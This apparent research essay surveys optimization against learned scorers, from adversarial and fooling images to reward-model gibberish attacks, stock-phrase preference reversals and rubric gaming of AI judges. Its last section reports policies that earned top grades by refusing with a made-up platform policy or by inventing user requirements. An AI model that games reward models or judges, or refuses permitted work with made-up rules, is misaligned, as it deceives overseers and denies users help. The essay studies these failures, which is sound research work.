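Gradient ascent can also start from a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues were responding to an earlier discovery that a change invisible to people could make a network label a picture of a lion as a library. The large number of values in an image explains much of this sensitivity. Suppose a score depends about equally on n pixel values, and an attacker changes each value by the same tiny amount. If the attacker chooses each direction to raise the score, the total change is about n times a single effect. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, leaving about √n times a single effect. A color image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, so the chosen change moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size.

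This explains why networks that handle noisy photographs well can still fail under attack. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so testing with it reveals little about what an optimizer will find.

Invisible perturbations are weaker evidence for the smiley-face prediction than fooling images are. The perturbed lion still looks like a lion, but the network mislabels it. A molecular smiley face is more like the fooling images of static and stitching, which score highly as things they don't look like.

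### Searching among faces

*Facing Asymmetry* (2024) comes close to running the thought experiment on Hibbard's own example. The study took 17 classifiers that recognize emotions from faces and, for each of six basic emotions, optimized the facial expressions of synthetic people to get the highest score. Some classifiers never gave a high score, whatever the expression. The study concludes that these classifiers also rely on parts of the face that expressions don't change. Fear scored low with all but one of the 17 classifiers.

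A classifier that partly ignores the expression has learned something other than the expression, much as *Magical Categories* warned. But this search could change only the expression, so every result had to be a face. A more literal test would let the optimizer change every pixel until a smile classifier's score stopped rising.

### The dispute over generated faces

An argument about such a test began with *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), an essay by Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the project AI Impacts. Grace was answering Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. His example was an AI that has every human value except boredom, and might therefore fill the future with endless repetitions of one excellent moment. Grace pointed out that one could call human faces fragile for the same reason, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet networks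 that learn to generate faces don't leave out noses. Grace included eight generated faces, without picking the best ones, and all of them looked normal. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose, but a system that learns from data needn't make either mistake.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but argued that the image they would rate as most face-like wouldn't look much like a human face.

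Grace and Soares were talking about different networks. Grace's faces came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator scores how much each image looks like a real photograph. The two train against each other, so when the generator exploits a flaw in the discriminator, the discriminator's next updates tend to remove it. Grace's evidence concerned the generator, which imitates the faces in its training data. Soares was asking what would get the highest score from the scorer if an optimizer could choose any input.

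One objection to Soares was that a generator's "most face-like image" should mean the one it produces from its most probable random input. That image is an ordinary human face. But the most probable output isn't generally the best one. A language model's most probable essay may be a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated to the end. Anyone who wants a very good essay has to search for high quality, and then errors in the measure of quality matter.

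Jacob Cannell, who shared Grace's doubts about Yudkowsky's argument, objected that modern image generators don't search in this way. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, as it learned to do in training. More computation makes the picture more realistic but doesn't turn the process into a search for the highest face score. Cannell expected that future AI systems could plan similarly, by generating realistic sequences of events that lead to a desired result. If the scorer in such a system were too weak, the failure would be like an image generator producing a realistic picture of a corpse when asked for a happy person. He thought the remedy was to keep improving the scorer alongside the generator.

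Ege Erdil, a researcher who discussed Grace's essay at length with Ronny Fernandez, thought this missed the point. He said people avoid generating faces by freezing a discriminator and maximizing its score because they know this would produce garbage. The same happens in biology when researchers train a network to predict some property of a protein and then naively search for the protein with the highest predicted value. Sampling avoids the problem, but an AI that only samples the actions people would take can't find plans that people wouldn't think of. Cannell answered that a planner could learn from simulated futures instead of human behavior.

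Fernandez drew a different conclusion from the conversation. People are nearly perfect judges of whether a picture shows a face, so a training process can correct any mistake it makes, but they are much worse at judging whether a plan is good. Even a scorer that copied human judgment exactly would approve some plans that merely look good. This is a serious objection to Grace's analogy, but it concerns the target rather than the concept, so it doesn't affect the original dispute with Hibbard.

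The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. Erdil was fairly sure that the image the discriminator scored highest wouldn't look like a face, although he didn't know whether anyone had tried it, and Cannell agreed that maximizing a discriminator's score works badly. They disagreed about whether useful AI systems will have to search that way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback combines generation with this kind of search. The policy starts as a generator that imitates human writing, and training then moves it toward whatever the reward model scores highest. Grace's evidence is a good guide to the start of that process, but Soares's challenge applies more as optimization continues.

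### Training on the worst case

The fooling images came from networks that had never met an attacker during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks against one. Ordinary training chooses weights that minimize the average loss on the training images. Their method, adversarial training, minimizes the average of

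max loss(x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to the image. For each batch, the algorithm uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted changes that increase the loss most. If a step exceeds ε, the algorithm returns to the nearest permitted image. After the search, it updates the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly.

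*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack Davis, describes an attack by Mądry and colleagues on such a network for handwritten digits. Small changes had little effect, and changes large enough to fool the network often no longer looked like random noise. The attack erased part of the loop to turn a 9 into a 7 or a 4, and part of the left side to turn an 8 into a 3. A person trying to change the digit by altering as little ink as possible would do much the same.

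Full-color images show a similar improvement. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) generated images by starting from random seeds and changing the pixels to maximize an adversarially trained classifier's score for a chosen class. The images looked realistic, even without a separate generator. This result comes closest to answering Soares's challenge, because optimizing a classifier's score produced pictures that looked like the chosen class.

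Still, the search in that study climbed from chosen starting points, so it doesn't show what the highest-scoring image would look like. At most, adversarial training guarantees good behavior near the training images. Davis also notes that Mądry and colleagues warned of attacks that don't rely on ordinary gradients, and that some of their altered digits still contain meaningless specks.

### When people follow the classifier

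If an adversarially trained network has learned roughly the human concept, altering an image in a way that changes the network's answer should change a person's answer too. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with 119 people recruited online. The researchers altered photographs to change a network's answer. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog or crab.

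The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With values between 0 and 1, two images can differ by at most 388, and two typical photographs differ by about 130. The experiment mostly stayed at or below 30, equivalent to changing every value by about 8% of its range. Random noise of that size doesn't affect people's answers.

Alterations designed against an ordinary network hardly affected people either. But when the researchers designed them against an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. The researchers could also steer people's answers toward a particular animal. At a budget of 30, people chose the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same budget, had no effect.

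Networks adversarially trained with a budget of 3 had the strongest effect on people. The effect was somewhat weaker with a budget of 10 and much weaker with a budget of 1. People typically needed alterations about twice as large as the best networks did before their answers changed as often.

This result favors Hibbard's position because it shows that a learned concept can track human judgment well outside its training data. The images were up to ten times as far from any photograph as the alterations used in training. The optimizer reached them by attacking the network, which, according to the smiley-face argument, should expose the network's mistakes.

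Two features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes. The budget kept every image close to its starting photograph, but no such limit would keep a molecular smiley face close to a person. The participants also had to pick one of the nine animals, with no option to answer "none of these". When the researchers started from pure noise, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, more often than when they started from photographs. Yet the images for some animals were often unconvincing, and a person who had to pick an animal would reasonably choose "bird" for a colored smear with something like a beak.

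The results also suggest that human perception has odd optima of its own. In the dispute over generated faces, one participant guessed that an image designed to excite a particular person's face-detecting brain cells as much as possible would look monstrous. Another pointed out that cartoons exaggerate facial features without looking monstrous to anyone. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes a mild 2023 version of this experiment, in which researchers designed synthetic images to activate a face-processing region of the brain, in some cases for one particular person. The images still showed faces, and they could also activate other face regions. The study doesn't show what an unrestricted search would find, and nobody can run gradient ascent on a brain as they can on a network.

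### Can more data and computing power remove the squiggles?

In 2018, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued about whether such errors would persist. Yudkowsky expected any function that gradient descent learns from human labels to have "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical of the training data but get a label that people would reject. He predicted that when people built human-level AI, every competitive method of supervised learning would still have squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them.

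Christiano's best guess was that networks make adversarial errors mostly because they are too small. A network needs more capacity to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to classify most photographs correctly, and more capacity requires more data. He thought adversarial training would probably work given enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

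Both predictions could turn out to be right, because Christiano was talking about small changes to natural images, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about anything a powerful intelligence could find.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes its title from this exchange and tentatively sides with Christiano. Davis sees Gaziv and colleagues' experiment as a clue that the squiggles can be removed, and describes two explanations that make adversarial errors less mysterious.

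One explanation is that the invisible patterns are useful for classification. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a classifier would put them in the wrong class, then trained a new network only on the altered images and the classifier's labels. The labels looked wrong to a person, as they would in a training set Davis imagines, where every bird is labelled "bicycle" and every bicycle "bird". Yet the new network did well on ordinary photographs. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes, and training a network only to predict labels does not discourage it from using them.

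The other explanation is geometrical. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on one of radius 1.3. After a million examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random points. But the boundary it learned between the two spheres was an ellipsoid, and along most of the ellipsoid's axes the boundary was in the wrong place.

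A simplified version shows how both can be true. Suppose that the network computes

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + αₙxₙ²

and answers "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. A point of the inner sphere that lies exactly on axis i gives a total of αᵢ, and the matching point of the outer sphere gives 1.69 × αᵢ. To be right on every axis, each αᵢ must lie between 0.59 and 1. But a random point spreads its length over all the axes, so its total comes out close to the average of the αs, or 1.69 times that average on the outer sphere. With 500 dimensions, half of the αs could be 0.3 and the other half 1.3. Every one of them is wrong, but the average is 0.8, and the network would misclassify fewer than one random point in a billion. An optimizer that pushed a point along one axis would find an error at once.

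This toy problem is a simple example of the smiley-face worry. The errors are on the spheres themselves, so they are within the data distribution, but no realistic amount of random testing would find them.

The strongest of several objections from Davis's readers is that adversarial training requires developers to specify in advance what the attacker may do. For photographs, researchers assume that any image within a small distance of a labeled one has the same label. They have no such rule for states of the world or for plans, where a powerful attacker could change almost anything. Developers could ask people to label each strange case, but this would be slow, and people might make mistakes that an optimizer could exploit. The reader who raised this objection also suspected that adversarial training only makes a network rely less on certain features, without changing how it generalizes.

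Others disagreed about whether scale is already helping. Ordinary networks tend to classify objects by texture, while people go by shape about 96% of the time. One very large vision network went by shape 87% of the time, which a reader took as evidence that larger networks make mistakes more like people's. The skeptical reader replied that researchers had been deliberately trying to close this gap, so size might not be the cause. Training by self-play doesn't seem to solve the problem either, since KataGo, a program that learned Go mostly by playing against itself, is also vulnerable to adversarial attack.

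Another objection is that some categories may have no smooth boundary to learn. A tiny change in a business plan can occasionally decide whether the business succeeds, so any predictor of success might have errors that a thorough search could find. This objection seems less relevant to the smiley face, because a human smile and a molecule are so different that a network would have to make a large error to confuse them.

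### Steering a generator with a score

Grace's and Soares's networks can also work together, much as a language model and a reward model do. In classifier guidance, a diffusion model generates a picture while a classifier's gradient nudges each step toward a chosen class. Roughly speaking, the aim is to produce each image x with probability proportional to

p(x) × p(y|x)^s

where p(x) is the generator's probability for the image, p(y|x) is the classifier's confidence in class y, and s is the strength of the guidance. This is the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy again. The generator is the reference policy, the score is the logarithm of the classifier's confidence, and β is 1/s.

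The formula gives some reason to expect guided pictures to look normal. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero, so a photograph with 90% confidence is already within 0.11 of the highest possible score. Even with s = 10, guidance would raise the probability of a fooling image with perfect confidence, relative to that photograph, by less than a factor of three. If the generator was already more than three times as likely to produce the photograph, the photograph remains more likely under guidance.

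In practice the classifier's errors still matter, because its gradient steers every step. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one, using the same generator, class and random starting noise. The adversarially trained classifier led to better pictures. According to the paper, this is because that classifier's gradients point toward features that people associate with the class, while an ordinary classifier's are less informative.

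The protection is weaker when the score is a learned measure of how much people like a picture. Developers can fine-tune an image generator on such a score, as they fine-tune a language model on a reward model. If the score has no upper limit, a large enough error in it can make even a very unlikely image common, as can happen with text under a KL penalty.

Cannell conceded a similar tradeoff for the planners he favored. When the scorer guides them more strongly, their plans score higher but become less realistic.

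## Searches for text that fools reward models

Text consists of tokens from a fixed list with nothing in between them, so an optimizer can't raise a reward model's score by making tiny changes, as it can with an image's pixels. Researchers have instead tried every short response, swapped tokens one at a time, or trained a language model to search. The last approach has found gibberish that leading open reward models score far above good answers. But nearly all gibberish scores badly, and researchers had to search deliberately to find the exceptions.

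### Every possible one-word answer

A search can cover every possible response if responses are limited to one token. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies have about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji, bits of code and blank space. Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

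The top words are sensible in the two rankings that the paper discusses most closely. A model with 2 billion parameters put "LOVE" first, followed by "felicity" and other spellings of "love". Another model from the same developer put "freedom" first. Both also ranked some odd entries near the top. The first model scored "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own, above "wonder" and "hope". The second model ranked ".life", which looks like a scrap of code or a web address, sixth.

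In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. Code fragments filled most of the lowest places in the second model's ranking. The worst error in the same ranking was that "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues suspect that the training data mention such groups mostly in responses that annotators rejected for being harmful. If so, the model learned to penalize the word rather than the harm.

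The researchers also asked the models to rate more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where the public ranks them. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. Most people wouldn't call a sports bra the greatest thing ever, but they would recognize it as an answer.

### Longer strings

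Searching every possible response quickly becomes impossible as responses get longer. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token responses and 17 million billion three-token ones. To search longer responses, Christian and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient, a method other researchers had developed for attacking chatbots. It starts from a placeholder such as a row of x's, uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would raise the score, makes promising swaps, and repeats.

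On the 2-billion-parameter model, the search soon produced formatted text. Bolding "LOVE" with double asterisks raised its score from 4.56 to 9.05. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference corresponds to odds of almost 90 to 1 that a person would prefer the bold version.

When the prompt no longer asked for a single word, the search turned a row of x's into a string that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scores 9.68. For a prompt about the worst thing ever, it found a string that ends "This famous response WINS!" These strings are ungrammatical but roughly on topic, and they contain a lot of warmth and self-praise, which a reward model might have learned to associate with good answers. They are more like the image of red stitching that a classifier labeled a baseball than like static. But they aren't evidence of an off-distribution optimum without the scores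 of well-written answers for comparison.

The similar search that Kwa and colleagues ran on Starling found even less, gaining under two points over ordinary responses.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues got much further in 2026 by training a language model to do the searching. They used reinforcement learning with the reward model's score as the only reward and no KL penalty, and they never used the reward model's weights. In these respects the attack resembles how a developer might train a chatbot. The one large difference is that the reward model was never given what the attacking model wrote.

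Language models store their vocabularies as numbered lists of tokens. In one version of the attack, a program shuffled the list at random and replaced each token the attacker wrote with the one the shuffle assigned to it. "The dog ran home" might reach the reward model as the same four unrelated fragments every time. In the other version, the program looked up the attacker's token numbers in the reward model's list, which comes from a different family of models and has a different order. Because the scrambling never changed, the attacker could learn which tokens to write to produce a high-scoring string. The scrambling also meant that the reward model received gibberish from the first step of training, so reinforcement learning could reinforce it from the start.

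The attacker trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The researchers tested it on 100 other prompts, with eight responses to each, and compared every response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Their main target, a Skywork reward model built on Llama, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public test. They repeated the attack on another Skywork reward model, built on Qwen.

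| Text scored | Llama-based model: average score | Beat GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Attack using another model's list | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack using a shuffled list | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best attack's 26.3-point lead, taken literally, implies odds of about 260 billion to 1 in favor of a person choosing the gibberish.

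One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeats programming names such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with scraps of several languages and stray punctuation. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. This is an alien exploit, since nobody would take it for an attempt at a story. It also outscored a real story, whereas the fooling images could at best tie with good photographs.

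The attacker seems to have found a method that works for almost any prompt. Across its eight responses to each prompt, the lowest score averaged 42.78 and the highest averaged 44.54.

A technical glitch doesn't seem to explain the attack's high scores on the Llama-based reward model. In the version that uses another model's list, some of the attacker's numbers are too large for the reward model's list, and the program replaced them with the last entry. That is probably why one published example keeps repeating a placeholder token that Llama's developers had reserved for future use. A reward model would have had little training on such a token, and a developer could easily filter it out. But the shuffled version left these special tokens in their places, so ordinary words never turned into them, and it scored even higher on the Llama-based model.

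It is a little less certain that the gibberish is an off-distribution optimum. To count as one, it must outscore any good ordinary response, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with only one GPT-5 answer per prompt, which wasn't optimized for the reward model being attacked. Sampling a thousand good answers and keeping the highest-scoring one would narrow the gap. The gibberish would probably still win on the Llama-based model, where it led by 26 points, but it might not on the Qwen-based model, where its average leads were 8.7 and 6.7 points and it won the two published examples by only 2.3 and 1.2. A better comparison would train the same attacker against the same reward model without the scrambler, to see how high readable text can score.

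Both targets also come from the same Skywork series, so they may share a weakness. The experiments show that a top-ranked open reward model gives high scores to some very bad inputs, and they make it likely that others do too. They don't show how the private reward models of large AI companies would perform.

### Why most gibberish scores badly

In the controls, random tokens scored consistently low. On the Llama-based model, they scored about 21 points below GPT-5's answers, and eight random strings paired with the same prompt typically differed by less than two points. No realistic number of extra samples would close that gap by chance. These results contradict a prediction that the smiley-face argument might seem to suggest, that a reward model would score unfamiliar text arbitrarily, rating some nonsense high and some low.

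On the Qwen-based model, 1% of the random strings (8 of 800) scored higher than GPT-5's answers. The researchers tested eight strings on each prompt, so most likely GPT-5's answer to a single prompt scored so low that all eight strings beat it.

Before training, the attacker's scrambled output scored −18.15 on average, even worse than random tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. Scrambling turns the most common English words into a handful of odd tokens that keep recurring, and the reward model may score such text lower than random tokens.

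Evidently the reward model had learned that nonsense is bad, even though its training comparisons probably contained little nonsense. It may have inherited this from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues found a hint of such inheritance in their one-word experiment, where more common words scored higher in eight of the ten models. (Only five still showed a clear effect after the researchers allowed for how positive each word was.)

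This supports Hibbard, because a learned measure of approval generalized correctly to almost all of a huge region of text that was rare or absent in its training data. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that exceptions exist and that an optimizer can find them. Reinforcement learning found them through ordinary small updates. The average score rose from −18.15 to 43.78, though the attacker's output was gibberish throughout.

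The high scores also drop sharply when the responses are cut short. For the version that borrows another model's list, the researchers truncated the Llama-based model's winning responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each piece. The shortest pieces scored below zero, and even at 1,792 tokens the average was about 7, ten points below GPT-5. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the average above 30.

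Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on length. But cutting a response short also removes its ending, so the high score may instead depend on something in the last 256 tokens. Training rewarded only whole responses, so it didn't push the attacker to make the earlier parts score well by themselves. Scoring the ending without the beginning would help separate the two explanations.

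Seven-eighths of an exploit received less reward than a good answer. This supports the earlier guess that a policy drifting from good prose toward the full exploit would lose reward on the way.

### Small edits that reverse a preference

Errors are much easier to find close to ordinary text. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of edits to the response pairs in RewardBench. They designed the edits by hand, without tuning them to any reward model, and chose ones that should not change which response was better. Some added typos or extra spaces around punctuation, and others paraphrased both responses. Top reward models consistently became less accurate, and under some of the edits they did worse than guessing.

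In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box and the wrong solution always gives it under a heading, so a reward model could pick the correct solution by its format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. The reward models had apparently relied partly on the format, but they must also have been responding to the mathematics, because 73% is still well above chance.

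Edits aimed at a particular reward model do more damage. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that uses gradients to find the five tokens in each response that most affect the gap between the paired responses' scores. GPT-4o then rewrites those spots without changing the meaning, and the process repeats until the preference flips, up to 15 times. The targets included the Llama-based Skywork model that later gave such high scores to gibberish. On a set of pairs about harmless behavior, that model initially ranked 61.9% correctly, and paraphrasing reversed 41.0% of those correct rankings.

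A cruder method appended a stock warning to the better response and a stock endorsement to the worse one. For example, a reward model may score the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, August 2, 1776, above "July 4, 1776". But it can reverse that ranking if the wrong answer includes the phrase "helpful and safe for general users" and the correct one includes a warning that it may be misleading. Such phrases reversed 36.0% of the Skywork model's correct rankings on the harmlessness pairs.

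The figures for a second set of pairs, about truthfulness, look more dramatic but are harder to interpret, at 63.1% for paraphrases and 85.0% for stock phrases. The Skywork model ranked only 28.4% of those pairs correctly before any edits, which is worse than guessing. An automatic similarity measure supplied the labels for the wrong answers, so some may be mistaken. The stock phrases are also a less convincing test than the paraphrases, because a person might reasonably mark down an answer that includes a warning about itself.

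These reversals are evidence of many small errors rather than a high peak. They change which of two readable answers scores higher, and a policy that exploited them would produce misplaced emphasis or self-endorsement rather than gibberish. But training can easily lead a chatbot to exploit them, because the answers involved are close to what it already writes.

### Whether ordinary training would get there

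Zhang and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about whether normal training would reach such gibberish, because they scrambled the policy's output and dropped the KL penalty. By the earlier calculation, that penalty would probably exclude text this improbable.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares an attack designed to help retrain reward models with a control, an ordinary policy trained for three times as long as the duration that gave the best results. The researchers looked for responses that scored above average on the proxy but near the bottom on a gold model. About 1% of the overtrained policy's responses to test prompts met this standard, compared with all of the attack's responses. Most of the overtrained policy's responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

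The overtrained policy did worse against three large public reward models. In 18% to 24% of cases, the reward model scored the policy's response higher than the alternative and the human judge disagreed with that ranking. This standard is much looser than requiring a terrible response, since the policy's response only had to be worse than the alternative.

The deliberate attack started from an ordinary chatbot and used no scrambler, but against one of the large reward models it learned to put nonsense in the middle of long answers. The attacker earned extra reward for responses that a second reward model scored badly. Training can therefore lead from good prose to partial gibberish, at least when something rewards the policy for getting worse.

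That extra push would be unnecessary if a reward model's errors could grow large enough, as an experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows. They trained a small language model on an ordinary reward model's score plus an artificial error that grew enormously with the number of times a response used the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it wrote "the" over and over, and its proxy reward passed a billion.

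The result shows how ordinary training can get from prose to nonsense despite a KL penalty. Each additional "the" raised the score, so there was no low-scoring region to cross. It doesn't show that real reward models contain a similar error, because the researchers built this one in themselves. Among natural reward models, the closest known case is probably one from 2020, where the most heavily optimized policy wrote that everyone "stubbornly postponees" things. That policy also started from decent prose and moved away from it without an attacker.

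## Training against AI judges

The searches described so far fooled reward models, which output only a score, whereas an AI judge writes its verdict as text. Developers give the judge the prompt, the response and grading instructions, often with a rubric or a reference answer. Some developers also let it reason at length before it decides.

There are good reasons to expect such a judge to resist nonsense. It learned what gibberish looks like from its general training, not from comparisons of passable answers, and developers can tell it to reject gibberish. A rubric replaces an overall impression of quality with narrow questions, such as whether the answer lists three symptoms. Most judges also grade on a fixed scale. If the top grade is 9, nonsense can tie with an excellent answer that gets a 9, but it can't win by 26 points the way gibberish did with a reward model.

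An AI judge reads its instructions and the response as one stretch of text, so a response can contain instructions aimed at the judge, or a statement that it has already passed. Ordinary reward models don't follow instructions, so the first trick is specific to AI judges.

### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the simplest failure by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model on questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock phrases that introduce a solution. The judge accepted these phrases even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

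The researchers then tried ten such responses on other judges, including single punctuation marks and a blank space. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%, although o1 accepted one phrase on 11% of the questions in another set. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking the majority of several verdicts, didn't reliably help.

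Automatic benchmarks that rank chatbots by an AI judge's verdicts have a similar weakness. In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that a program can win these benchmarks by giving the same reply to every question.

Newer judges do better on these tests, but not uniformly. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 empty or deceptive answers on two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.6 accepted a lone symbol as the correct answer to 85% of mathematics problems, though it rejected nearly all the other answers. Qwen3.8 accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5% of problems. Researchers had already published all these patterns, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle patterns that nobody has tried.

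A lone symbol is an alien exploit, but it is much easier for a policy to reach than two thousand tokens of gibberish.

### Weak judges, strong judges and their rubrics

The exploits look more ordinary when judges grade with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge marked every criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

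Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria the policy had just started getting credit for and calculated the share that all three panel members said the answers did not meet. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% by the end of the medical run, and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it ranged from 15% to 28%, with no upward trend.

But quality declined only slightly. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of the medical run, while the panel's score for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the same policy's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

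Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored both higher than the smaller policy, but the share of new credit that was undeserved rose by about 25 points in every case. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that a larger policy exploited a reward model no sooner than a smaller one.

The undeserved credit came from mundane exploits. A language model sorted 53,447 cases into three groups of similar size. Some answers satisfied only part of a multi-part criterion, some left a claim for the judge to infer, and some covered the right topic without making the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both judges' mistakes fell into the three groups in nearly the same proportions. Training also lengthened medical answers, to about four times their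 original length with the weak judge and nearly three times with the strong one.

Even an accurate judge can't make up for a bad rubric. After the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared the answers without one. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but the panel's average rating for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 out of 7, and for conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content.

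The judge mostly applied the rubric correctly, so the problem was a wrong target rather than a wrong concept. The reversal may be somewhat exaggerated because, in the comparison without a rubric, the panel was instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one.

Developers often have language models write the rubrics, which adds another source of error. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven recent models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question asked for a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no trials of prevention. Under one model's rubric, "0.0%" earned full marks on the prevention criterion, as if the absence of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored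 100, while an honest answer that no figure could be derived scored 36.

Across 150 such questions, an attacking model exploited between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics, meaning it found a dishonest answer that scored at least as high as the honest one. These rates depend heavily on the check used to detect dishonesty. On a harder subset, changing only that check raised one model's rate from 33% to 76%. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training is usually given only the question. The study therefore shows that bad high-scoring answers exist under rubrics written by current models, but not that training would find them.

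### A judge that reasons

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes how a policy learned to completely fool GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. In that paper, the researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its grades, from 0 to 9. Some of these gave a grade immediately, while others first reasoned in writing, as the gold judge did.

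The familiar pattern appeared in policies trained against judges that graded immediately. Most of these policies eventually received the top grade from the training judge, while the gold judge's grades rose and then fell sharply. Larger training judges only delayed the fall, and giving the training judge rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent it.

For policies trained against the judges that reasoned, the gold judge's grades improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose quickly and stayed high. But a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B got its high grades by refusing to answer. Asked for an essay on which habits to change in order to succeed, it claimed that a platform policy forbade essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge accepted the made-up policy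 and gave the refusal a 9. The model used the same strategy in all 100 responses that the researchers inspected.

The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against this trick, but it still gave high grades. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the policy's answers with another model's on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of hard prompts. Policies trained from two other starting models scored lower on the benchmark.

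A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It added to the user's request made-up requirements that its own answer satisfied and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

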